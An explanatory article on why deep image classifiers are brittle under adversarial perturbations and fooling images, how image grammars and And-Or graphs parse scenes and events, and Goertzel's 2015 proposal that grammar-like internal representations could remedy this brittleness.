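# Image grammars and compositional representations as a remedy for brittle deep-learning perception

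## Brittle image recognition and the idea of a visual grammar

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "race car". The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These networks are also brittle, which means that a change to an image that should not matter can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The change can be so slight that a person would not notice it.

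One proposed remedy is an image grammar, which breaks a scene into objects and objects into parts, much as a grammar of a language breaks a sentence into phrases and phrases into words. In 2015 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed that networks would stop failing this way if their internal states had that kind of structure. Whether trained networks develop compositional internal states, meaning states made of reusable components, is a separate question from whether such components make a network harder to fool.

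### From pixels to a confidence

An image classifier receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, processes this list in eight layers. The first layer slides 96 filters across the picture, each covering 11 by 11 pixels and moving four pixels at a time. At each position, the filter multiplies the pixel values by a set of weights and adds up the products. The layer replaces any negative sum with zero and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The second layer applies 256 filters to these activations, and three more convolutional layers follow. In the last three layers, every unit uses all the activations from the layer before it, and the final layer produces 1,000 scores, one per category.

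A final step, the softmax, turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$ into confidences:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The category with the highest confidence is the network's answer. The confidences always add up to 1, so a standard classifier has no category for "none of these", although it can assign low confidence to every category.

The weights start out random. Training adjusts them, using 1.3 million labelled photographs from a collection called ImageNet, to raise the confidence in the right label. The labels name only the whole object, not parts such as an eye or a wheel, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether the intermediate layers have come to represent those parts.

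### Adversarial perturbations

Write $f(x)$ for the label that a classifier gives to image $x$. An adversarial perturbation is a small change $d$, chosen to make the label wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the smallest one by

$$\Delta(x) = \min_d \|d\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+d) \neq f(x)$$

where $\|d\|_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, taken over all pixel values at once. Other norms give other notions of "small". The $\ell_\infty$ norm, now the usual choice in benchmarks, looks only at the largest change to any single value.

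If a linear classifier chooses between two categories by the sign of $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is $d = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$, which has length $|g(x)|/\|w\|$. A deep network has a curved boundary, so the DeepFool method approximates it by a flat one, takes the corresponding step, and repeats until the label flips. For GoogLeNet, a successor to AlexNet, the changes DeepFool found averaged about 0.2% of the length of the image vector. The true minimum may be smaller, since a greedy search can miss it.

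The discovery came two years earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They chose a wrong label $l$ in advance and looked for the smallest change $d$ to an image $x$ that gave $f(x+d) = l$, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Because this is hard to solve exactly, they instead minimised $c\|d\| + \text{loss}(x+d,\, l)$, where the first term keeps the change small, the second falls as the network's confidence in $l$ rises, and $c$ sets the balance. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried. AlexNet labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich", and the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065.

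Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, showed that the direction of a change to an image affected the networks far more than its size, so the networks were not just sensitive to noise. One small network made no errors on its training images, but an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel made it get all of them wrong. Random noise of nearly twice that size caused it no errors. In another comparison, noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits still left 51% of the answers correct.

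Some of the perturbations also misled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Images altered to defeat one network misled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, but a network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, those rates rose to 98% and 43%, against under 3% for random noise of equal size. The weakness is therefore not specific to one training run, though at the original, barely visible size the perturbations seldom transferred to a network trained on different data. Mathematicians have since looked for the cause, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concludes that the weakness is common to most networks of this type.

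Defences have reduced the problem but not removed it. The standard defence, adversarial training, feeds perturbed images to the network while it learns. Researchers usually measure its success by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 hardened models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2024. The most robust ImageNet model classified 78.80% of clean images correctly and 62.12% under attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 4/255. The best ordinary model reached 91.0% on clean images. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten categories, the most robust model scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack at a limit of 8/255.

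### Fooling images

An adversarial perturbation alters a picture of something. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) tested whether a network would find a familiar object in an image made without starting from a picture of one. They used an evolutionary search that mutated images at random and kept, for each category, the image that had so far drawn the highest confidence. In one version, every pixel mutated independently. In the other, a small auxiliary network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

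On MNIST, both versions soon produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with independent pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 21.59%, although confidence reached at least 99% for 45 of them. The patterned images were far more effective, with a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. Images like these, which are meaningless to people but which a network assigns to a familiar category with high confidence, are called fooling images. Strictly speaking, they are not cases of brittleness, because they never had a correct label.

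The fooling images hint at what the networks had learned. One for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many repeated such a feature many times. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. They argued that a network that had learned the global arrangement of an object should be less confident when a picture contains many pairs of fox ears. The drops were small, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, but it is the most direct evidence that the networks lacked a visual grammar.

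The same team tested whether a network could learn to recognise fooling images by adding them to the training set as a separate category, retraining the network and running the search again. On ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, fifteen rounds of this made no lasting difference. Even the ImageNet success looks shallow, because the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of pattern generator into the fooling category. It seems to have learned the generator's style rather than the features that identify an object.

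Making a network robust to small perturbations also does not make it categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and had people choose between the two classifiers' labels. Seventeen other robust classifiers matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between people.

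### Occlusion and unfamiliar combinations

Writers also use "brittle" for two failures that occur without anyone searching for a weakness. One is occlusion, where something hides part of the object. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, occlusion removes information, and it affects people too. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, laid stripes across photographs of objects and showed them to 165 people for 150 milliseconds each. The stripes reduced people's accuracy at judging whether a second picture showed the same kind of object from 93.0% to between 85.5% and 87.4%. People and most transformers (a newer network design) did worst with stripes in the colours of the background, while older convolutional networks did worst with plain black stripes.

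We can no longer assume that networks cope with occlusion worse than people do. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 58 models and 19 people on heavily distorted pictures. Where stickers or geometric shapes covered the object, the best model clearly beat the best person, probably in part by using the background. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports the reverse for geometric masks of varying opacity. People did better at every level, and at one of the stronger settings even the best models missed about 13% of the images that people got right. The two studies used different masks and models, so they do not flatly contradict each other, but they do show that "handles occlusion" is too coarse a description of any network.

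Networks can also fail when the picture is intact and the object is in full view, if the training set never paired that object with that attribute. A network that has seen only yellow bananas and blue cars, for example, may not recognise a blue banana. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) attributes this failure to training sets that contain few of the possible pairings, which favours memorising the frequent ones. An attack limited to 4/255 per pixel value cannot turn a yellow banana blue, so robust accuracy does not measure how well a network handles new combinations.

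### A grammar for a face

A grammar is a finite set of rules that generates a large set of structures. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) describe the small grammar behind a language test called SCAN. It uses 13 words to generate 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice".

The same device works for pictures once the rules mention positions. A toy grammar for faces needs three production rules, each of which replaces a whole by its parts or by one of several alternatives:

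- A face consists of two eyes side by side, a nose between and below them, and a mouth below the nose.
- An eye is open or closed.
- A mouth is smiling, neutral or open.

These rules already cover twelve faces, including a wink with an open mouth, even if no training picture showed that combination. In an And-Or graph, the face rule is an And-node and the other two rules are Or-nodes. A picture's parse graph records which rules and alternatives account for that picture.

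A visual grammar can reject a picture with forty eyes because it breaks the rule for a face, however realistic each eye looks. When a scarf covers the mouth, the grammar can still use the eyes and nose as evidence for a face. Small perturbations are harder to handle because the rules apply to parts such as eyes and mouths, which the system must first find in the pixels. If a brittle network finds them, a perturbation that fools the network will also give the grammar the wrong parts.

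### Three meanings of "compositional"

Researchers mean different things when they call a network compositional. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) pointed out that some studies tested whether networks use rules, others whether they process hierarchy, and others whether they split an input into reusable parts. Three meanings matter for vision.

The face grammar provides a *part-whole decomposition*, an internal state from which one can read off the parts, their positions, and the whole they make up.

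*Separable attributes* are properties, such as colour and shape, that a network represents independently of each other. Such a representation is often called "disentangled". In the simplest version, linear factorization, the vector for a combination is a sum with one term per attribute value: $z(\text{red, circle}) = u_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{circle}}$. No single unit has to represent "red". Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most excited a single unit had no more in common than those that most excited a random mixture of units, though they judged this by eye.

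*Success on new combinations*, or compositional generalization, concerns behaviour: the network answers correctly about pairings it never met in training.

Separable attributes fall short of a part-whole decomposition. If each attribute has its own vector, the vectors for a red circle and a blue square add up to the same total as those for a blue circle and a red square. A plain sum therefore does not solve the binding problem, which is keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object.

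Representing attributes separately does not guarantee success on new combinations either. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw a blurry spot at position $(x, y)$ from an input that encoded $x$ and $y$ in entirely separate units. Training covered every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ but left out the combinations in one region, such as the centre of the image. When given a position in that region, the networks drew several spots, superimposing memorised images that shared the right $x$ or the right $y$. Their later layers had mixed the two coordinates together. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, likewise describe disentangled models as extremely limited on new combinations. They got better results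 from models that represent a scene object by object, which coped with new combinations of both properties and objects. The test on properties was new, since earlier work on such models had concentrated on combinations of objects, as *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) also notes. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relation between disentanglement and compositional generalization unclear.

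The link looks firmer in the opposite direction. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a model with perfect performance on new combinations must have linearly factorized representations, given certain requirements on how it generalizes. The experiments in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* are consistent with this, since additive structure appeared as training covered more of the possible combinations. But the argument depends heavily on perfect performance, which real networks do not achieve.

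*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) holds that behavioural evidence can settle whether a learner is compositional, since the concept exists to explain behaviour. Vegner and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that some animals passed a test of the concepts "same" and "different" merely by responding to how varied a set of items was, and that simple modelling tricks can do well on SCAN without any structured representation. Failure is ambiguous too, because a network may hold well-structured representations in one module and lose the benefit in the next. They advise checking that a test really requires the ability in question, and then examining the network's internals.

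None of the three meanings includes robustness to small changes in pixels. A network could identify every part of a panda, separate its colour from its shape, recognise it in unfamiliar surroundings, and still classify it as a gibbon after a perturbation too small for people to see.

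## How an image grammar represents, parses and learns

Engineers wrote grammars for pictures decades before deep networks. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, K. S. Fu and his school developed syntactic pattern recognition, which describes a pattern by symbols and the rules for combining them. The method suits one-dimensional signals. For example, a program can approximate a heartbeat trace by a sequence of sloping line segments, give each kind of segment a letter, and check whether the string fits a grammar for healthy heartbeats or one for a disorder.

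A string grammar has four components. Terminal symbols are the smallest units, such as words or line segments. Non-terminal symbols stand for larger units, such as a noun phrase. A start symbol stands for the whole. Production rules replace non-terminals until only terminals remain. The language of the grammar is the set of all strings the rules can produce.

Fu also sketched a grammar for a scene of toy blocks, with links for "supports" and "is next to". But programs of the time could not reliably find a block's faces, or any other symbol, in a real photograph. Zhu and Mumford (2006), in *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, call this the semantic gap and consider it the most obvious reason the field was mostly inactive for about 25 years. They designed their formalism, which many later systems adopted, to close this gap.

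### Why a string grammar is not enough

Every phrase in a sentence is an unbroken run of words, so a ten-word sentence has only 55 candidate phrases. Regions of a picture have no left-to-right order and can take any shape. Chua and Felzenszwalb (2016) point out in *Scene Grammars, Factor Graphs, and Belief Propagation* that the number of runs grows with the square of a sentence's length, while the number of connected regions grows exponentially with the number of pixels. An image grammar therefore has to replace word order with explicit spatial relations, such as "above", "parallel to" or "hinged at".

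Unlike a grammar for sentences, an image grammar also has to deal with scale. A face can fill a photograph or occupy only a few dozen pixels of it. A program can find eyes and a mouth in the large face, but the small one has no distinguishable parts, so the program has to match it as a single patch. Zhu and Mumford handle this by letting any node end in a ready-made template instead of splitting further.

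When a man stands in front of a field, he occludes part of it, and the visible strips on either side of him belong to one surface although they do not touch. Zhu and Mumford add nodes for the hidden part of the field and link them to the visible parts. The main clue to occlusion is the T-junction, where the edge of a far object runs into the edge of a nearer one.

Pictures also contain grass, gravel and other textures that have no useful parts. For these, the formalism instead uses statistical models of how neighbouring pixels vary together.

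### Nodes, relations and the parse graph

Zhu and Mumford represent an image grammar as an And-Or graph. The graph has And-nodes and Or-nodes, like the toy face grammar, and also *terminal nodes*, which are patches or templates that a program can compare directly with the image. Every part listed at an And-node must be present, though some may be hidden.

The lowest terminals are simple shapes: blobs, bars, edges, corners and junctions. Like a Lego brick, each has a fixed number of points, called "bonds", where it can join a neighbour. In one 300-by-240-pixel photograph, these shapes covered about a quarter of the pixels, and texture models filled in the rest. The full description took about 3,000 bytes and was enough to synthesize a similar-looking picture.

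*Relations* are sideways links between nodes. At the bottom they join the bonds of neighbouring shapes. Higher up they hold parts in place, as a hinge joins the hands of a clock. Between whole objects they record, for example, that a table supports a cup. These links make the grammar context-sensitive because whether a part fits depends on its neighbours as well as on the whole it belongs to.

Zhu and Mumford write a picture's parse graph as $pg = (pt, E)$, where $pt$ is the tree of wholes and parts and $E$ is the set of relations among them.

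A small graph can represent many pictures because its choices multiply. One of Zhu and Mumford's examples has 10 And-nodes, 30 Or-nodes and 81 terminals, and yields 531,441 combinations, though some may be identical. Different objects can also share nodes, so a grammar needs only one description of a wheel for both cars and trucks.

### Scoring two readings of a clock

Most pictures allow more than one parse, so the grammar needs a way to rank them. Zhu and Mumford give each parse graph the probability

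$$p(pg) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-\mathcal{E}(pg)}$$

where the total cost, or "energy", is

$$\mathcal{E}(pg) = \sum_{v} \lambda_v(\omega(v)) + \sum_{t} \lambda_t(\alpha(t)) + \sum_{(i,j)} \lambda_{ij}(v_i, v_j)$$

The first sum covers the Or-nodes in the parse. It penalises the alternative $\omega(v)$ chosen at each node $v$, with larger penalties for rarer alternatives. The second sum covers the terminals and And-nodes and penalises unusual attributes $\alpha(t)$, such as an odd size or orientation. The third covers the relations and penalises pairs of parts that fit together badly. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all parse graphs add up to 1.

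This is the parse's prior probability, which does not depend on the picture. To interpret a picture $I$, the program multiplies this prior by $p(I \mid pg)$, which measures how well the parse accounts for the pixels, and looks for the parse with the highest product.

A clock shows how the terms interact. The example is Zhu and Mumford's, with simplified rules and invented probabilities:

- A clock consists of hands, numerals and a frame.
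- The hands are an hour hand and a minute hand (0.7), or those two and a second hand (0.3).
- Each hand is plain (0.9) or arrow-tipped (0.1).
- The numerals are Arabic (0.6), Roman (0.3) or absent (0.1).
- The frame is a single ring (0.8) or a double ring (0.2).

Two hands can take $2 \times 2 = 4$ forms and three hands can take 8, which makes 12 sets of hands. With three options for the numerals and two for the frame, the five rules generate $12 \times 3 \times 2 = 72$ kinds of clock, not counting variation in position or size.

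Suppose a photograph of a clock shows two plain hands, Arabic numerals, a single ring, and a thin stroke on the dial that could be a scratch or a plain second hand. Each choice in a reading has a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of its probability. Both readings have the same penalties for the numerals, the frame and the first two hands, so these cancel. Suppose also that an unexplained stroke has a penalty of 3, and that the hinge relation has a penalty of 0 if the stroke starts at the pivot and 4 if it clearly misses.

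| Cost | Two hands and a scratch | Three hands, stroke meets pivot | Three hands, stroke misses pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of hands | 0.36 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Style of the second hand | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Unexplained stroke | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Total | 3.36 | 1.31 | 5.31 |

If the stroke meets the pivot, the three-handed clock is nearly eight times as probable as the scratch ($e^{3.36-1.31} \approx 7.8$), but the scratch is about seven times as probable as the clock if the stroke misses. So a grammar has decision boundaries too, and a small change near one can flip the answer. But if the program has found the stroke and the pivot correctly, this boundary depends on whether they meet, which a person would also check.

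### Finding the parse

A program cannot score every possible parse of a photograph, so Zhu and Mumford's algorithm builds one piece by piece, alternating between proposals from the image and predictions from the grammar. For every node, it keeps an "open" list of candidates and a "closed" list of accepted ones.

The bottom-up step fills the open lists with candidates. Some come from detectors that scan the image for a part or a whole object. Others come from combining parts. For example, if two of an object's three parts are in plausible positions, the program proposes the object and marks the third part as missing. Each candidate gets a weight, a quick estimate of how much more probable it is than the competing explanation.

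The top-down step takes the candidate with the highest weight and checks it more carefully against the pixels. If the candidate passes, it joins the parse graph, and the program searches for its missing parts where the grammar predicts them. Accepting one candidate also lowers the weights of any others that cover the same pixels. The cycle repeats until no remaining candidate is good enough. This greedy version can leave an early mistake in place, so a slower, randomised version may also take accepted nodes apart.

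Zhu and Mumford illustrate the process with a bicycle that is partly hidden by clutter. A circle detector finds the two wheels. The program cannot yet tell front from back, so it proposes frames facing both ways and keeps the one that best matches the edges in the picture. The seat and handlebar are hidden, so the program picks plausible versions at random from the grammar. The finished parse therefore includes some parts that are based on evidence in the picture and others that come only from the grammar.

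There is some evidence that top-down predictions help. *Bottom-Up/Top-Down Image Parsing with Attribute Grammar* (Han and Zhu, 2009) describes a parser for buildings and rooms. Its only terminal is a rectangle, and its rules arrange rectangles in rows, grids, nests and boxes. Zhu and Mumford report a test on 25 images in which adding top-down predictions detected rectangles much better than the bottom-up detector alone. Some rectangles were so faint or well hidden that the parser could recover them only from context. The test was small, but it supports the claim about occlusion. It did not test the claim about tiny pixel changes, since it came years before anyone had described adversarial perturbations.

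Chua and Felzenszwalb consider candidates together rather than committing to one at a time. Their face grammar gives each part a rectangle of allowed positions relative to the face, and also lets eyes, noses and mouths occur on their own. The belief propagation algorithm then passes probabilities back and forth along the grammar's rules. Evidence for a mouth raises the probability of a face above it, which in turn raises the probability of two eyes in the right places. Weak evidence for several parts can therefore add up, though the effect of a false detection can presumably spread the same way.

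### Learning the probabilities, the relations and the rules

The probabilities at Or-nodes are easy to learn from pictures that people have already parsed. The best estimate is the share of cases in which each alternative occurs:

$$p(A \to \beta_i) = \frac{\#(A \to \beta_i)}{\sum_j \#(A \to \beta_j)}$$

If 70 of 100 annotated clocks have two hands, the probability of two hands is 0.7.

Learning relations between parts takes more work. Zhu and Mumford start with a grammar that has no relations and use it to generate random clocks, which have the right parts in absurd places. The program compares these with real clocks and finds the relation whose statistics differ most, giving more weight to common relations. It adds that relation to the grammar and adjusts the relation's cost function until its statistics match in the generated and real clocks. Then it generates a new batch and repeats the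 process. The program matched the relative positions of the parts first, then their relative sizes, then the hinge between the hands, and finally which parts contain which. The generated clocks looked more realistic at each stage.

This gives a grammar an advantage when examples are scarce. Zhu and Mumford report that 20 to 50 distinct examples per category were usually enough. In an experiment with 33 categories, adding examples generated by the grammar to the training set improved recognition by 15%. These examples recombined known parts into objects absent from the original training set, a kind of compositional generalization that is difficult for ordinary networks.

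Learning the rules themselves was the weak point. One natural test of whether $A$ and $B$ form a larger unit is whether they occur together more often than chance predicts:

$$\log_2 \frac{p(A \text{ and } B)}{p(A)\,p(B)}$$

If each of two shapes appears in 5% of images and the pair appears in 1%, the pair is four times as common as chance would predict, and the binding strength is 2 bits. But co-occurrence depends on which pictures the program gets. To learn that a car door is a separate part, it needs pictures of cars with the doors open as well as closed, and somebody has to select them. In 2006 Zhu and Mumford knew of no significant progress on learning the whole structure automatically. They also doubted that statistics alone could determine the vocabulary of parts, because which parts are useful depends on the vision system's purpose.

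Researchers built a grammar of clothing by hand. They photographed 50 students on a high chair against a plain background, and an artist sketched each picture. The researchers then cut the sketches into collars, sleeves, hands and shoes and used these parts to construct the And-Or graph. Later work automated more of this process. In *Unsupervised Structure Learning of Stochastic And-Or Grammars*, Tu, Pavlovskaia and Zhu start from a trivial grammar and repeatedly add compositions and alternatives that make the grammar more probable given the data. They applied the method to both images and events.

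### Grammars of events

The same formalism describes actions when the parts follow one another in time. In a temporal And-Or graph, an And-node lists the steps of an activity in order, an Or-node lists different ways to carry out a step, and the terminals are short actions. In *Learning and Parsing Video Events with Goal and Intent Prediction*, Pei, Si and colleagues define these short actions by relations that a program can detect in the video, such as "the person is bending" and "the hand touches the phone". The probability of an action is proportional to the product of the probabilities of its relations, so a low probability for one relation lowers the probability of the whole action.

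Two activities with a microwave oven show what the grammar adds:

- Heating food: open the door, put food in, close the door, open the door, take food out.
- Cleaning: open the door, wipe, close the door.

An Earley parser, an algorithm from the study of language, reads the actions one by one, keeps every rule that still fits, and marks its position in each. After "open the door", both rules fit. After "put food in", only the heating rule does. Once the door closes, the next action in that rule is "open the door", so the parser predicts that the person will open it again. A model that used only the latest action could not make this prediction, because people close the door in both activities.

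Pei and colleagues use the same idea to fill gaps. In their example, a man picks up a cup and walks to a box of tea, but then answers the phone. He then goes to the water dispenser, where the camera cannot see his hands, and later drinks. A parser that can set one event aside while another interrupts it can still recognise the tea-making and infer that he poured water while his hands were hidden. However, the researchers identified the objects in each scene semi-automatically, because the detectors of the time could not do it reliably alone.

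In *Predicting Human Activities Using Stochastic Grammar*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2017) tested an event grammar on 120 videos of everyday activities, training on three people and testing on a fourth. The grammar identified the current action correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the best rival, a graphical model without a grammar, and 46.6% for a convolutional network that used only single images. When predicting actions over the next three seconds, the grammar scored 55.2% and the graphical model 49.6%. The small number of videos put the neural network at a disadvantage, so the closer comparison with the graphical model is a better test of the grammar's value.

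The results also show how a grammar copes with bad input. In one video of a person stacking objects, the detectors labelled only 50.9% of the actions correctly, and reasoning with the grammar raised this to 86.7%. When the detectors made more serious mistakes, the sequence of actions often broke the grammar's rules, so the parser could not parse it. Qi and colleagues then had to replace the sequence with the most similar one from a collection of valid sequences. *A Generalized Earley Parser for Human Activity Parsing and Prediction*, by Qi, Jia and colleagues, offers a neater solution, a parser that takes a classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels and searches for the most probable sequence that obeys the grammar. A wrong label then does less damage, as long as the classifier still gives the right one some probability. This would not help against a perturbation that makes the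 classifier confidently wrong.

### Why convolutional networks took over

Li, Song and Wu (2017) write in *AOGNets* that image grammars were among the dominant methods in computer vision before deep learning, but acknowledge that these grammars often perform worse than neural networks. Three obstacles held image grammars back.

The semantic gap never fully closed, because local evidence for a part is often ambiguous. In one of Zhu and Mumford's pictures, a man's face and the background behind it have nearly the same brightness, and the program makes his nose too long. The grammar can correct such errors only if the right candidate is also on the list. *Deep Structured Generative Models* (2018) also attributes the limits of most earlier grammars to their choice of terminals, which were line segments, rectangles and small patches. A convolutional network avoids the problem by learning its own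 features from the pixels, so it doesn't have to decide whether a particular edge belongs to a nose.

Search also required a lot of computation. A standard algorithm finds the best parse of a sentence in time proportional to the cube of its length, because it can try every point at which a phrase might split. This is infeasible for images, which have exponentially many possible regions. Friesen and Domingos explain in *Submodular Field Grammars* that earlier systems allowed only simple regions such as rectangles, or sampled a few of the possible splits. Their method allows regions of any shape and finds a good split quickly by assuming that neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same part. It guarantees only a locally optimal parse, and it works only for grammars whose rules never refer back to themselves. It also takes its input features from a convolutional network.

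Even with a manageable set of splits, a parser has to decide which detector or prediction to run next. Zhu and Mumford left this scheduling problem open. One later method tried to learn a schedule from examples, but *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Scheduling Activity Recognition* notes that there was usually too little training data to cover the huge number of situations a parser can encounter. A convolutional network avoids this problem because it runs the same sequence of operations on every image.

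The last obstacle was annotation. Zhu founded an institute in China whose full-time staff drew parse graphs by hand. By November 2006 its database held 636,748 images with 3.9 million labelled objects and parts, but 587,391 were video frames, which tend to resemble one another. ImageNet needed only one label per photograph, and AlexNet learned 1,000 categories from it, while the grammar experiments that Zhu and Mumford describe covered at most 33. Zhu and Mumford had criticised learning methods for needing too many examples, but collecting the examples proved easier than writing the grammars.

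Grammars are still used where the structure is known in advance or where people want to see the parts. *Leveraging Surgical Activity Grammar for Primary Intention Prediction in Laparoscopy Procedures* (2024) uses an And-Or graph to divide keyhole operations into phases and actions. *Parse Graph-Based Visual-Language Interaction for Human Pose Estimation* (2025) builds a parse graph of the body into a neural network that locates people's joints. Li, Song and Wu used a grammar to lay out the connections of a neural network.

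Newer systems can work without a handwritten grammar. In *Compositional SVG Generation via VLM-Driven Hierarchical Semantic Parsing* (2026), a vision-language model (a network that handles both pictures and text) divides an image into named parts, divides those parts again, and turns the resulting tree into an editable drawing.

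## Goertzel's proposal and the related arguments

By 2015 the technology industry was funding convolutional networks heavily, while work on image grammars had nearly stopped. In *Are There Deep Reasons Underlying the Pathologies of Today's Deep Learning Algorithms?* (2015), Ben Goertzel proposed that a network should still learn from examples, but that its internal states should end up amounting to a grammar's description of the picture. The ten-page conference paper contains no experiments or proofs. Goertzel presents its main claims as hypotheses and suspicions, but they are specific enough to test.

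### Overfitting to the kind of problem

Goertzel starts from the experiments by Szegedy, Nguyen and their colleagues. He calls confident answers to fooling images the "random images pathology", and wrong answers after an adversarial perturbation the "brittleness pathology". He wrote that researchers had shown both only for convolutional networks, and he expected other deep networks to share them. But Szegedy and colleagues had already found adversarial perturbations for networks without convolutional layers. Goertzel also thought that neither pathology mattered in practice, since a camera hardly ever produces such an image by chance. His argument doesn't cover attackers, who search for such images deliberately.

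Goertzel saw the failures as symptoms of networks "overfitting to the kind of problem they've been posed". In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on its training pictures but badly on new pictures from the same source, whereas these networks did well on the new pictures too. Training had rewarded them only for choosing the right label, so they learned whatever combinations of visual features separated the categories, whether or not those combinations were useful for anything else.

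Goertzel argues that a person who recognises a dog also recognises its eyes, ears, nose and fur. These features are still visible after an adversarial perturbation, so the person still sees a dog. From this he conjectures a theorem that the pathologies occur if and only if the learning algorithm fails to recognise the high-level features that people commonly recognise.

If the diagnosis is right, more photographs of the same kind should not help much, but a different training task might. Goertzel was curious about one candidate, difference target propagation. Standard training measures the error at the top of the network and passes it back down through the layers, while difference target propagation tries to minimise reconstruction error at each level. Goertzel left open whether this would produce a grammar inside the network. There is some reason to doubt it, because good reconstruction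 doesn't require parts; a computer can reconstruct a face very well from a JPEG file, for example, although the file doesn't represent the nose as a separate part.

KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, a reply to press coverage of the same experiments, had already pointed out that many of the reported flaws affect nearly all machine learning algorithms. This makes depth a less likely cause, but it doesn't count against Goertzel's proposal, because a simple linear classifier doesn't represent eyes and ears either. A classifier that did represent them and was still brittle would count against it.

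### The two propositions

Goertzel made the idea more precise in two propositions, which he described as intuitive rather than formal:

- Proposition 1: suppose someone uses a moderately complex, formally defined image grammar to generate a large collection of images in several everyday categories. Current deep networks trained on this collection would show both pathologies.
- Proposition 2: for a deep network to avoid both pathologies, there would need to be a reasonably straightforward mapping from the activity on its layers to the elements of a reasonably simple image grammar. Someone looking at the activity could then read out how the picture breaks down into parts. Goertzel meant this to hold for natural photographs as well as for images from a grammar.

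In the clock grammar, for example, activity on a middle layer might indicate two plain hands, Arabic numerals and a single ring, and activity on a higher layer might indicate that they form a clock. The network would not have to store a parse graph explicitly, as long as a simple procedure could recover one.

Proposition 1 is useful mainly as a controlled experiment. With photographs, brittleness has many possible causes, such as wrong labels or an unrepresentative collection. A grammar can generate any number of images, each with a correct label and a known parse.

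That would help test a rival explanation. *Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018) attributes adversarial perturbations partly to the finite size of datasets. Training covers a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images, so some unseen images are always very close to the training images, and the network is likely to get some of them wrong. If this were the whole explanation, brittleness should fade as the grammar supplied more training images, and Proposition 1 would fail for large enough collections. If brittleness persisted however many images the grammar supplied, dataset size would be a poor explanation.

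The phrase "moderately complex" leaves a loophole. If a network trained on one grammar proved robust, a defender of Proposition 1 could reply that the grammar was too simple. A fair test would use several grammars of increasing complexity, chosen in advance.

Confirming Proposition 1 would show that data with a grammatical structure are not enough to make an ordinary network robust, but it would leave open whether a network that had learned the grammar would do better. As a next step, Goertzel suggested generating images from a grammar, working out what it takes for a network to learn that grammar, and then applying the same algorithm to photographs.

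### A necessary condition is not a remedy

The abstract of Goertzel's paper suggests working around both pathologies by developing networks whose states match grammar decompositions. For that to work, a decomposition has to be *sufficient* for robustness. Proposition 2 claims only that it is *necessary*. Write $D$ for "has a readable decomposition" and $R$ for "avoids both pathologies". Then

$$\text{Proposition 2: } R \Rightarrow D \qquad\qquad \text{the remedy: } D \Rightarrow R$$

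Either of these could be true without the other. The conjectured theorem runs in both directions, so Goertzel evidently believed in sufficiency too. But the conjecture is about recognising features such as eyes and fur. That is a weaker condition than $D$, because a grammar also has to record how the parts fit together.

Different observations would refute each claim:

| | Avoids both pathologies | Shows a pathology |
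|---|---|---|
| Readable decomposition | Consistent with both claims | Refutes the remedy |
| No readable decomposition | Refutes Proposition 2 | Consistent with both claims |

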